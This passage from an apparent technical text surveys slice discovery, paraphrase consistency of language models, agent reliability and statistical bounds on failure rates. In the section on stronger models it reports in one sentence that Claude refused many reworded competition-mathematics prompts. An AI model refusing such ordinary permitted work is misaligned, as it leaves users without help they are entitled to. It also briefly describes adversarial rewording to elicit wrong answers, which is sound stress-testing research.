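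How well a description fitted its group did not predict whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the description, only 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Plumb and colleagues explain how this can happen. If a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a method that returns only the other 10% will make it look as if the model always fails on such photographs.

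The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For one group, all three wrote that the network misses broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions.

### Language models and generated images

Newer tools rely more on language models to describe these groups. *VISLIX* (2025) uses one model to explain each error in a group and another to summarize the explanations, and it lets users edit the result or define their own slice. *GH-ESD* (2025) first has a language model list reasons why a vision model might fail, then retrieves or clusters images that fit each reason. *LADDER* (2024) looks for features whose absence is associated with errors, such as chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

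Text classifiers also have slices. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, searched for groups of comments that a model wrongly judges to be toxic or harmless. In their method, a person labels the errors whose group is least certain. For several slices, the method identified the members with competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the available labels.

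A description can be tested directly by using a text-to-image model to generate images that match it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a program that writes prompts, such as one for a dog standing on grass, generates the images and records the classifier's score for each. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a prompt until the resulting images strongly activate chosen units in the classifier, then uses this to describe what those units respond to. As with other generated tests, someone has to check the images.

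Longer lists of slices also create work. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that some slices reflect noise, and ranks slices by how consistent their wrong answers are and how similar their members are. Failures on two slices may also share a cause. In an experiment for *HiBug2*, repairing a model on one slice also improved it on related ones, so the number of slices can differ from the number of faults.

### Slices that arise by chance

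A search over many groups will find some with low accuracy by chance, even if the model has no weakness. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on every kind of image, and a program checks 1,000 separate groups of 100 images each. There is about a 99% chance that the model scores 88% or lower on at least one group. On new images of the same kind, it will again be right about 95% of the time. Medical researchers have the same problem when they search a trial for patients who respond unusually. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) calls this the winner's curse, because an analyst picks the subgroup for its extreme result.

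Chung and colleagues note that eight tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Slice Finder therefore sets an allowance for false alarms across the whole search. Each test uses some of it, and each significant result adds to it. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely in SliceLine, because it returns only a few slices, requires a minimum slice size and leaves the results for people to inspect. The minimum size does help, but returning only the worst few slices favors slices that look bad by chance, and the students' descriptions show that inspection is a weak safeguard.

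The more reliable remedy is to test each slice on data that was not used to find it. *SubROC* (2025) searches one part of the data for slices and tests them on the other. For each slice, it draws 1,000 random subsets with the same size and mix of labels, and checks how often the model does as badly on them. It then corrects for the number of slices tested. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) notes that splitting the data requires no further assumptions but may miss real effects because the samples are smaller.

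Checking a single suspected slice can take little new data. If the detector's accuracy on wet roads at night is 60%, it will make six or more errors on 30 new photographs of those conditions over 99% of the time, compared with about 0.3% of the time if its accuracy is 95%.

### What slices add to a division of the inputs

A division made before testing covers every input, whereas slice discovery returns only groups where the model makes many errors. These groups can help improve an existing division. For example, if slice discovery finds many errors on wet roads at night, a tester with one cell for all night scenes would split it into wet and dry roads, based on measured errors rather than an expert's guess.

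The new cell is still not an equivalence class, because the detector is right on 300 of the 500 wet nights, so a single test there passes 60% of the time. Domino's groups also depend on each image's correct label and the model's answer, so a tester can't place a new image in one without running the model and checking the result. Hamlet and Taylor's perfect classes had the same drawback. Naming slices matters because a correct description in words lets a tester place new images without doing this.

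A tester who finds one slice still knows little about the other inputs. In the example, the remaining 9,500 photographs still include 300 errors. Fifty of them could come from one faulty camera whose images the detector always gets wrong. By default, SliceLine would skip this group, because its minimum slice size for 10,000 inputs is 100. If no column records the camera, searching the columns cannot find the group, whatever its size. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes this problem in medical imaging, where the recorded information often does not match the clinically important failures.

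Searching the network's internal values may not find the group either. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how hospitals take images, so inputs that fail because of such variation may be scattered among inputs that pass. d'Eon and colleagues write that their method can reveal a systematic error but cannot prove that a model has none, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security. All these methods also need examples of the failure, so none of them can report a slice for snow if the collection contains no photographs of snow.

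## Rewordings of the same request to language models

Large language models receive the same request in many wordings, so the natural cell for such a model is the set of all *prompts* (texts sent to the model) that mean the same thing. A model that answers one of them correctly should answer the others correctly too. Nobody can list every request people might make, so a tester chooses some requests and builds a cell around each. Anyone can add prompts to a cell by rewording the request, whereas a tester who has no photographs of snow has to wait for winter or generate images.

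### A chain of small rewordings

Suppose a shop had sales of $600,000 last year and made a profit of $40,000. Someone could ask:

1. How much profit did the shop make last year?
2. How much did the shop make last year?
3. How much money did the shop take in last year?

Many people would accept the second question as a looser version of the first, and the third as another way to put the second. But the answer to the first is $40,000 and the answer to the third $600,000. Sameness of meaning therefore does not carry over from one pair to the next, just as similarity did not in the chain of images from a pedestrian to an empty road. Comparing every rewording with one original does not solve this, because if the tester starts from the second question, both others are one small step away, and the cell contains questions with different answers.

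Software often measures how similar two texts are in meaning by converting each to an embedding and calculating the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way. A cosine of 0.93 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees. If successive rewordings each turn the embedding by that angle in the same direction, its cosine with the original falls to 0.73 after two rewordings and 0.43 after three.

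Whether two wordings are equivalent also depends on the task. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes rewordings of robot instructions, such as one to pick up a bowl and place it on a plate. A language model judge rejected a rewording that used "drop" because dropping is not careful placement, even though the rewording had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original. "Drop" and "place" would be interchangeable for a program that only has to identify which object the instruction mentions. If the task is to correct a sentence's spelling, replacing even one word of that sentence with a synonym changes the correct output.

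### Building and checking the cells

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. Its invariance tests change the input in a way that should not affect the answer and check that the answer stays the same, like the one-pixel shift that Salay and Czarnecki proposed for images. Testers can produce many such cases from a template, a sentence with blanks that a program fills from word lists. For example, changing the city in "The food on my flight to ___ was excellent" should not affect whether a program rates the review as positive.

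Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the format of prompts. These trivial changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). That was the most extreme case, and the models tested are now several generations old, but format still affects comparisons between models. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how closely a ranking of models keeps its order when the prompts change, with 1 meaning that the order stays the same. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score was 0.87 for replacing words and only 0.67 for changing quotation marks.

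Most recent studies have a language model write the rewordings. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, describe a typical procedure:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites a question, following a cue such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone".
2. A program discards rewordings that share more than 80% of their words with the original.
3. Two other models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, judge whether the rewording asks the same thing.
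4. A model trained to recognize entailment scores how surely each text implies the other, and both scores must exceed 0.75.

Strict logical entailment in both directions is an equivalence relation, because if *a* implies *b* and *b* implies *c*, then *a* implies *c*. Scores above 0.75 need not carry over in this way. The procedure also compares each rewording only with the original, so it could still allow a cell like the one with the shop's profit and sales.

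People checked 1,072 of the resulting pairs and agreed with the procedure on 97–98% of them. The few disagreements still matter because a cell contains several rewordings. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, agreement was 96.9% and a typical cell had six rewordings besides the original. If every disagreement were a bad rewording and they occurred independently, about 17% of such cells would contain at least one. A tester would then attribute some failures to the model that were caused by bad rewordings.

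The judge check matters more than the embedding check. In the robot study, the two checks rejected 118 of 2,000 candidates, and the judge accounted for 115 of these. A rewording can pass both checks and still be unnatural. One of the study's instructions begins "the plate is where the black bowl between it and the ramekin", which few people would say to a robot.

### Scores for a test plan

Three scores are useful. The *mean* is the share of correct answers over all questions and wordings. The *worst wording* is the lowest accuracy of any single wording, which applies when all questions use the same set of templates. *Correct throughout* is the share of cells in which the model is right under every wording tried. In the next table, three invented models each answer five questions in four templates and get 12 of the 20 answers right:

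| Model | Pattern of correct answers | Mean | Worst wording | Correct throughout | Correct at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | three questions right in every template, two in none | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | each question right in two or three templates, each template right for three questions | 60% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| C | two templates right for every question, one for two questions, one for none | 60% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

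Model A satisfies the uniformity hypothesis in every cell, so one test per question would have been enough. Developers could fix model C by rewriting each request into one of its two good templates, but model B has no good template. When each question has its own rewordings, the score on the worst wording of each question equals the share of questions answered correctly in every wording.

In their second study, Faghih and colleagues gave up to 21 models questions with typically 7 to 10 wordings each. The table shows the median model's results on five of the six question sets:

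| Question set | Correct in the original wording | Correct throughout | Correct at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |

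The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the GSM8K questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. The share was 23% for tool calls and 65% for TruthfulQA. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass the others in the same equivalence class, as with shifted images.

The correct-throughout score cannot rise as a tester adds wordings, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many were used. If a model is right on *c* of *m* wordings, the chance that it is right on all of *k* wordings drawn at random from them is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*). A question answered correctly in 8 of 10 wordings therefore scores 56/252, or 22%, for five wordings. Using the same *k* for every cell makes scores comparable between cells with different numbers of wordings.

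The choice of score depends on what happens after a wrong answer. If a checker catches errors and the user can try again, being right at least once may be enough. Otherwise the model has to be right every time. When applied to five wordings, these two criteria ranked the models in opposite orders in 62 of 118 pairs whose means differed by at most two points. On MMLU, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same mean, but Llama-3 8B scored 10.0 points higher on being right all five times and 9.3 points lower on being right at least once.

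### Random answers and sensitivity to wording

A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. It calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks less likely words, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. A tester who runs each of two wordings once and gets one right answer and one wrong answer cannot tell whether the wording or the random draw caused the difference.

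Repeated runs can separate them. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability *p*, two runs disagree, meaning that exactly one is right, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If another wording has probability *q*, a run of each disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). This exceeds the average disagreement within the two wordings by exactly (*p* − *q*)², which is the part due to the wording:

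| Correct, first wording | Correct, second wording | Disagreement between two runs of the same wording | Disagreement between runs of different wordings | Due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| 90% | 50% | 34% | 50% | 16 points |

Faghih and colleagues compared disagreement between wordings with disagreement between repeated runs, using four models, three question sets, seven wordings per question and five runs per wording at a temperature of 0.7. Different wordings disagreed more often than repeated runs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between runs. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for its results to differ.

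All five runs were correct less often, by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points, when each used a different wording than when all used the same one. Testers who only repeat a prompt therefore overestimate how reliable the model will be for people who phrase the request their own way. Repeats are still needed at temperature zero, because the computers that run the models introduce small variations, and two runs differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases.

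Repeating a request is informative even without rewording it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one type in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. Their scores on the first run were too close to tell the models apart. In *EarthRecord* (2026), twelve models answered 226 questions about changes in land use three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in some runs and wrong in others on 13 questions, and the much weaker GPT-6 Luna was inconsistent in this way on 100.

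### Grouping the answers by meaning

All these scores require a known correct answer. *Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, requires only the model's own answers. The tester runs a prompt several times and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. This divides the outputs into cells instead of the inputs. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

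−(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

For example, a tester might ask ten times when a bridge opened. If eight answers mean 1932 and two mean 1936, the semantic entropy is 0.50. If all ten mean 1932, the entropy is 0, even if every answer uses different words. A high value suggests the model may be guessing.

The measure can also separate the two sources of inconsistency. The tester calculates the entropy of the answers to each wording, averages these values, and compares the average with the entropy of a pool containing equally many answers from each wording. If one wording always produces 1932 and another always produces 1936, the average is 0 and the pooled entropy is 0.69, so all the variation comes from the wording.

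A model that always gives the same wrong date has an entropy of 0, so low entropy is not evidence of a correct answer. The groups also have the same problem as the shop questions. A lenient check might match "the early 1930s" with both "1931" and "1932", which contradict each other. If the program compares each new answer with the first member of each group, the three answers form one group when "the early 1930s" comes first and two groups when it comes last.

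### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the strictest recent test of consistency on simple questions. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers began with elementary errors that people had shared on social media and identified 23 skills behind them, 20 of which are in the final test. They wrote new starting questions for these skills. Each question had to test a single skill, be easy to explain and to solve without special knowledge, and make a failure look absurd. At least one of five models from the spring of 2026 also had to answer it incorrectly at least once in four tries.

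The final version of Humanity's First Exam has 136 families of four questions. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family consists of a starting question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. A family is therefore more than a set of rewordings, and its questions can have different correct answers. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each question correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in total.

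The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try but earned credit for only 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. Claude Fable 5.2 earned credit for 73.7% of the families, and the weakest model for 18.6%.

Astra's family score is high for its error rate. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have answered all 16 questions correctly in only 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of the families. The higher score means its errors cluster in a few families. If nearly all of them come from the 7.6% of families without credit, Astra gets almost 30% of the questions in those families wrong, and a single test in such a family would pass about 70% of the time.

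About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, although only 58% of the questions include an image. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the main kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text.

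These failure rates do not carry over to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that a model had already failed. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the five best models. The family score mixes repeats with variants, so it does not show which of them caused a failure. The researchers also define a score for four correct answers to the same question, and comparing the two scores would separate these causes.

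### Stronger models and longer reasoning

The strongest models handle most changes to the text well. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 changes to competition mathematics problems. The leading commercial models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) finds that stronger models handle surface changes well if the meaning stays the same.

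*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to reword questions so that they keep their meaning but lead another model to a wrong answer. Stronger models made fewer errors on any single rewording, but they still failed on the worst one for a considerable share of questions. These wordings are rare, so a tester who draws a few at random will often miss them.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more stable under rewording. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that larger models are less stable than smaller ones of the same family. But in Faghih and colleagues' data, moving to a larger model of the same family raised the average share of GSM8K questions answered correctly under every wording from 67.7% to 81.0%. The studies use different measures. The first tracks how much a model's score changes after a rewording, so a weak model that fails under every wording counts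 as perfectly stable.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not reliably make it more consistent across rewordings. For all six sizes of Qwen3, reasoning raised the share of GSM8K questions answered correctly under every wording. On MMLU, it lowered that share by 10.9 points on average, while accuracy fell by only 3.0. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that judge from images how well a robot has followed an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to wording but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Averaging a model's scores over several wordings reduced both inconsistency and error.

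### Agents

A model that misreads a single question gives one wrong answer, but an agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an agent that misreads its instructions can carry the mistake into all its later actions.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents based on 15 models and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They measured sensitivity to wording by dividing an agent's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, counting any result above 1 as 1. This ratio can miss changes in individual tasks, as average accuracy did for shifted images, so a test plan should also report the share of tasks the agent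 gets right under every wording.

Responses to open-ended instructions can be particularly sensitive to rewording. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents no task and told them in slightly different ways that they were free to act. In one scenario, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, replied that it needed an instruction in 60% of the runs that used the original prompt, in none that used one rewording, and in all that used another. There is no single correct response here, so a tester can only record that the behavior changed.

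On some other tasks, rewording barely changes the results. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models answered a psychological questionnaire ten times in reworded form, and their average scores correlated at 0.99 with those for the published wording.

### Wordings that people actually use

When another language model writes the rewordings in a cell, the cell contains whatever that model happened to produce, and each rewording counts equally. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a claim about reliability should specify how often each task occurs and how its wording and formatting vary in actual use. Faghih and colleagues likewise suggest weighting each wording by how often people use it.

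The weights can change the result considerably. Model C in the table of invented models had a mean of 60% when all four templates counted equally. If 80% of users write in its two good templates and the rest are split evenly between the other two, it answers 84% of requests correctly. If only 20% write in the good templates, it answers 36% correctly.

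## Estimating failure rates when groups are not uniform

The weighting used for model C's templates works for any division of the inputs. For each cell, a tester needs to know how often the system fails there and how often inputs from the cell occur in use. The cells do not have to be uniform, but each needs a random sample of tests instead of a single test.

### What a run of passed tests shows

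Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of the inputs in a cell, and a tester draws *n* of them at random. All the tests pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this probability is below 5%, a run without failures would be surprising, so a tester who sees one can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The largest value that remains solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

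The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, and −ln 0.05 is 3.0. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 passed tests, and showing it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Chen and colleagues give the same formula for other confidence levels, with 0.05 replaced by another number.

A single failure among the *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. Developers will normally repair the fault, but the earlier passes then apply only to the old version of the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a worse fault, and that only another long run without failures can give confidence that it did not.

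The formula also assumes independent tests, but a car's camera records each pedestrian in many nearly identical frames. If 300,000 frames show only 3,000 separate situations, the bound is closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 100,000.

### One bound per cell or one for all uses

With 1,000 cells, running 299 tests in each takes about 300,000 tests. If all of them pass, the tester can claim a failure rate below 1% in any given cell. Each of these claims has a 5% risk of error, so the tester needs 986 passing tests per cell, or nearly a million in total, to claim with 95% confidence that all 1,000 hold at once. If the tester instead draws 300,000 tests at random from real use and all of them pass, they can claim, also with 95% confidence, that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 100,000 uses overall.

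A safety argument that limits the number of accidents across a fleet depends on the overall failure rate, which a random sample from use can estimate with fewer tests. Equal numbers of tests per cell can be a poor substitute. If 90% of uses fall in one cell and only 299 tests cover it, the bound on the overall rate is about 0.9%. A random sample also doesn't require a list of features. If 2% of street photographs show snow on the road, about 6,000 of the 300,000 sampled will show it, even if nobody listed snow as a feature.

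A requirement to detect children who cross at night in heavy rain concerns one cell. If that situation arises once in a million uses, 300,000 random tests have only a 26% chance of including it, so the tester has to stage it or search for recordings of it. Bounds per cell also stay valid if the cells start to occur at different rates. If the failure rate is below 1% in every cell, it is below 1% for any mix of cells.

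Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compare testing methods by how reliable a program is after the failures found have been repaired. Suppose 90% of uses fall in one cell, and a fault there causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 uses of the program. Another fault makes every input fail in a cell that occurs once in a million uses. Testing each of 1,000 cells once always finds the rare fault and almost never the common one. A thousand tests drawn at random from the program's uses have a 63% chance of finding the common fault, and repairing it improves reliability a thousand times as much as repairing the rare one. The comparison would change if only the rare fault were deadly, because Frankl and colleagues measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures.

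### The weighted sum and proportional sampling

If cell *i* accounts for a share *w*ᵢ of all uses and the system fails on a share λᵢ of its inputs, the overall failure rate is

λ = *w*₁λ₁ + *w*₂λ₂ + … + *w*ₘλₘ.

Photographs of wet roads at night made up 5% of the collection. The pedestrian detector from the search for slices failed on 40% of them and on 3.2% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 3.2% ≈ 5%.

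*Proportional sampling* gives each cell a share of the tests equal to its share of the uses. All *n* tests then pass with probability

[(1 − λ₁)^*w*₁ × … × (1 − λₘ)^*w*ₘ]ⁿ.

The expression in brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the cells' pass rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, which here is the overall pass rate, 1 − λ. Proportional tests are therefore never more likely to miss every failure than *n* tests drawn at random. For the detector, the probability that all 20 photographs pass is 36% if they are drawn at random, and 33% if one is from a wet night and 19 are not. Proportional testing has no advantage when all cells have the same failure rate.

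The 3/*n* bound on the overall rate therefore also holds for a proportional sample. If the 1,000 cells are equally common, 300 passed tests per cell support both the claim about any given cell and the claim about all uses. Proportional sampling also makes the estimate of the rate more precise, so the detector would need about 14% fewer photographs than with random sampling for the same precision.

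The allocation rarely gives every cell a whole number of tests. Chen and colleagues approximate it with a simple rule that starts with one test per cell and then gives each further test to the cell with the lowest ratio of tests to size. Rounding weakens the guarantee, so random testing can do slightly better in unfavorable cases. Their theorem measures a cell's size by its number of inputs because they aim to find faults, but the argument also holds when size is the cell's share of real use.

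### A reliability estimate for classifiers

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the weighted sum to neural networks. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into small cells that, by *r*-separation, should each have a single correct label.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell in use by spreading a small amount of probability around every collected example and adding it up.
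3. Run the network on random inputs from each cell and record the share it gets wrong.
4. Add up the failure rates, weighted by the probabilities, and calculate an upper confidence bound.

A cell that contains labeled examples takes their label. If those examples have different labels, the method assumes that the network always fails in that cell. If a cell contains no labeled examples, the method treats the network's most common answer there as correct.

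The researchers tried the method on points in a square, where they could test every cell, and on two image datasets. For the images, they divided the latent space of a VAE and tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10:

| Data | Error on the test set | Average failure rate of the cells | Failure rate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
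| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The estimates for images are higher than the test error because the network often fails on slightly altered copies of images that it classifies correctly. The result for the square is harder to accept because the test error and the weighted rate differ by a factor of almost four. They should estimate the same quantity, since Zhao and colleagues assume that the collected data represent real use. The rule for empty cells may explain part of the difference, because a cell in which the network is always wrong counts as having no failures.

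The upper bound for the square also looks too low. The paper reports 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the reported bound matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the number listed as the variance. If that number is a variance, the bound should be about 0.9%. The paper gives no bounds for the images.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* extends the method by sampling balls around collected images and weighting each by its estimated probability. It includes trials with a simulated underwater robot and a real wheeled robot that recognizes traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate of the underwater robot's detector, but it reduced the average precision of the wheeled robot's detector from 0.98 to about 0.81. The authors warn that this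 loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. The method does not estimate failure rates for kinds of scene that are absent from the collected images.

Both versions assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell and that errors in the individual estimates are independent. The researchers admit that independence is hard to justify. Their assumption that the data reflects real use often fails too, because developers usually collect similar numbers of examples for each label, regardless of how often each label occurs in use. Developers can correct the weights with unlabeled recordings from operation, which are much cheaper than labeled ones.

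### When the mix of inputs changes

The operational profile is the least certain part of a weighted estimate. A new product has no record of use, different customers use it differently, and their habits change. If the same pedestrian detector is used in a town where wet nights make up 15% of driving instead of 5%, its failure rate rises from 5% to 8.7%.

A tester who has a separate failure rate for each cell can update the weights without running new tests. This works only if those rates stay the same, which is doubtful if the new town also has different street lighting. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the profile continuously during operation and adding software that detects sudden changes.

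### The cost and accuracy of labels

Every test also needs a correct answer to compare with the system's output. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect classifier appears to fail about 300 times in 300,000 tests. Missed failures are more dangerous than these false ones. If reviewers notice only 60% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests with no reported failures is 5/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

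Sometimes nobody observes the correct answer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a car's planned maneuver. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, braking may or may not have been necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on how they model other drivers. The paper also shows that logs that count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

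Several recent methods need fewer human labels because they combine them with automated judgments. *Prediction-powered inference*, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies to evaluation, runs an automated judge on a large sample and corrects the result using a small human-labeled sample. Suppose the judge flags 8% of 20,000 outputs as failures. On another 500 outputs, people find failures in 5% and the judge flags 9%. The judge overestimates by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 8% − 4% = 4%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, and it is more precise when the judge's verdicts track people's more closely. Luo and colleagues' combination of real and simulated drives works similarly.

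Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, also choose which inputs people should label. In experiments on tables and images, this produced valid confidence intervals with substantially fewer labels. Such methods often choose the inputs on which a model is least certain, which works well if this uncertainty reflects the model's errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) examines a weakness of this approach, which is that the uncertainty is hard to measure.

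These methods help most at moderate failure rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) calculates the rate that a judge should report for a system exactly at the permitted limit:

reported limit = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × permitted failure rate.

If the judge detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs, it will flag 2.88% of outputs from a system that fails 1% of the time, and 2% from a system that never fails. Measuring the false alarm rate on 500 correct outputs already leaves a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. If the permitted failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the judge will flag 2.0009% of outputs at that limit, and no affordable number of labels could distinguish this from 2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also corrects for both kinds of judge error and extends the calculation to separate cells.

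*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) presents a method for estimating the rates of rarer failures. The method makes failures more common, scans unlabeled outputs to choose a suitable setting, and labels a single batch of 1,024 outputs at that setting. On short expressions and computer code, its estimates matched direct counts down to a few failures per 100,000 outputs. Importance sampling was sometimes far off, because the sample either missed the rare failures or included one that dominated the result. The comparison included only failures that direct testing had found at least five times, so it does not show how well the method works for rates too low to count.

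### Rates too low to test

A network that processes ten images per second reaches 100,000 in less than three hours, so a bound of 1 failure in 100,000 images allows about one failure every three hours. Safety targets for aircraft allow far fewer failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system at this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

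Repairing faults along the way does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% of inputs between the first and the sixth repair. By their model, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to expose the faults that cause the most failures first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less.

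They also give a simple rule for an observer without prior knowledge. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability of another *t* hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A thousand hours without failure thus give an even chance of another thousand.

The limit depends on the kind of system. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take 1.3 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. They write that faster computers make very long simulated tests feasible, but leave doubt about whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

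### Prior evidence, redundancy and monitoring

An assessor may have other reasons to trust a system, such as proofs or experience with similar products. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this evidence with test results without requiring a complete set of prior beliefs. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with those statements. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the formulas.

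Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before testing, that a system fails in at most 1 in 100,000 uses. The worst-case probability that it passes its first 10,000 uses is 81%. After 10,000 uses without failure, the worst-case probability that it also passes the next 10,000 is 88%, compared with 50% for an observer without prior knowledge. The 88% figure assumes that the remaining 10% of the assessor's prior belief falls on a failure rate of about 8 in 100,000, because a much less reliable system would probably have failed already.

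Most of the confidence in this example therefore comes from the prior belief, which needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues intended their estimates for classifiers to provide that justification. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative inference to road tests of automated cars and allows for failures during the tests. Salako and Muhammad caution that even small departures from independence between successive uses can change the results considerably.

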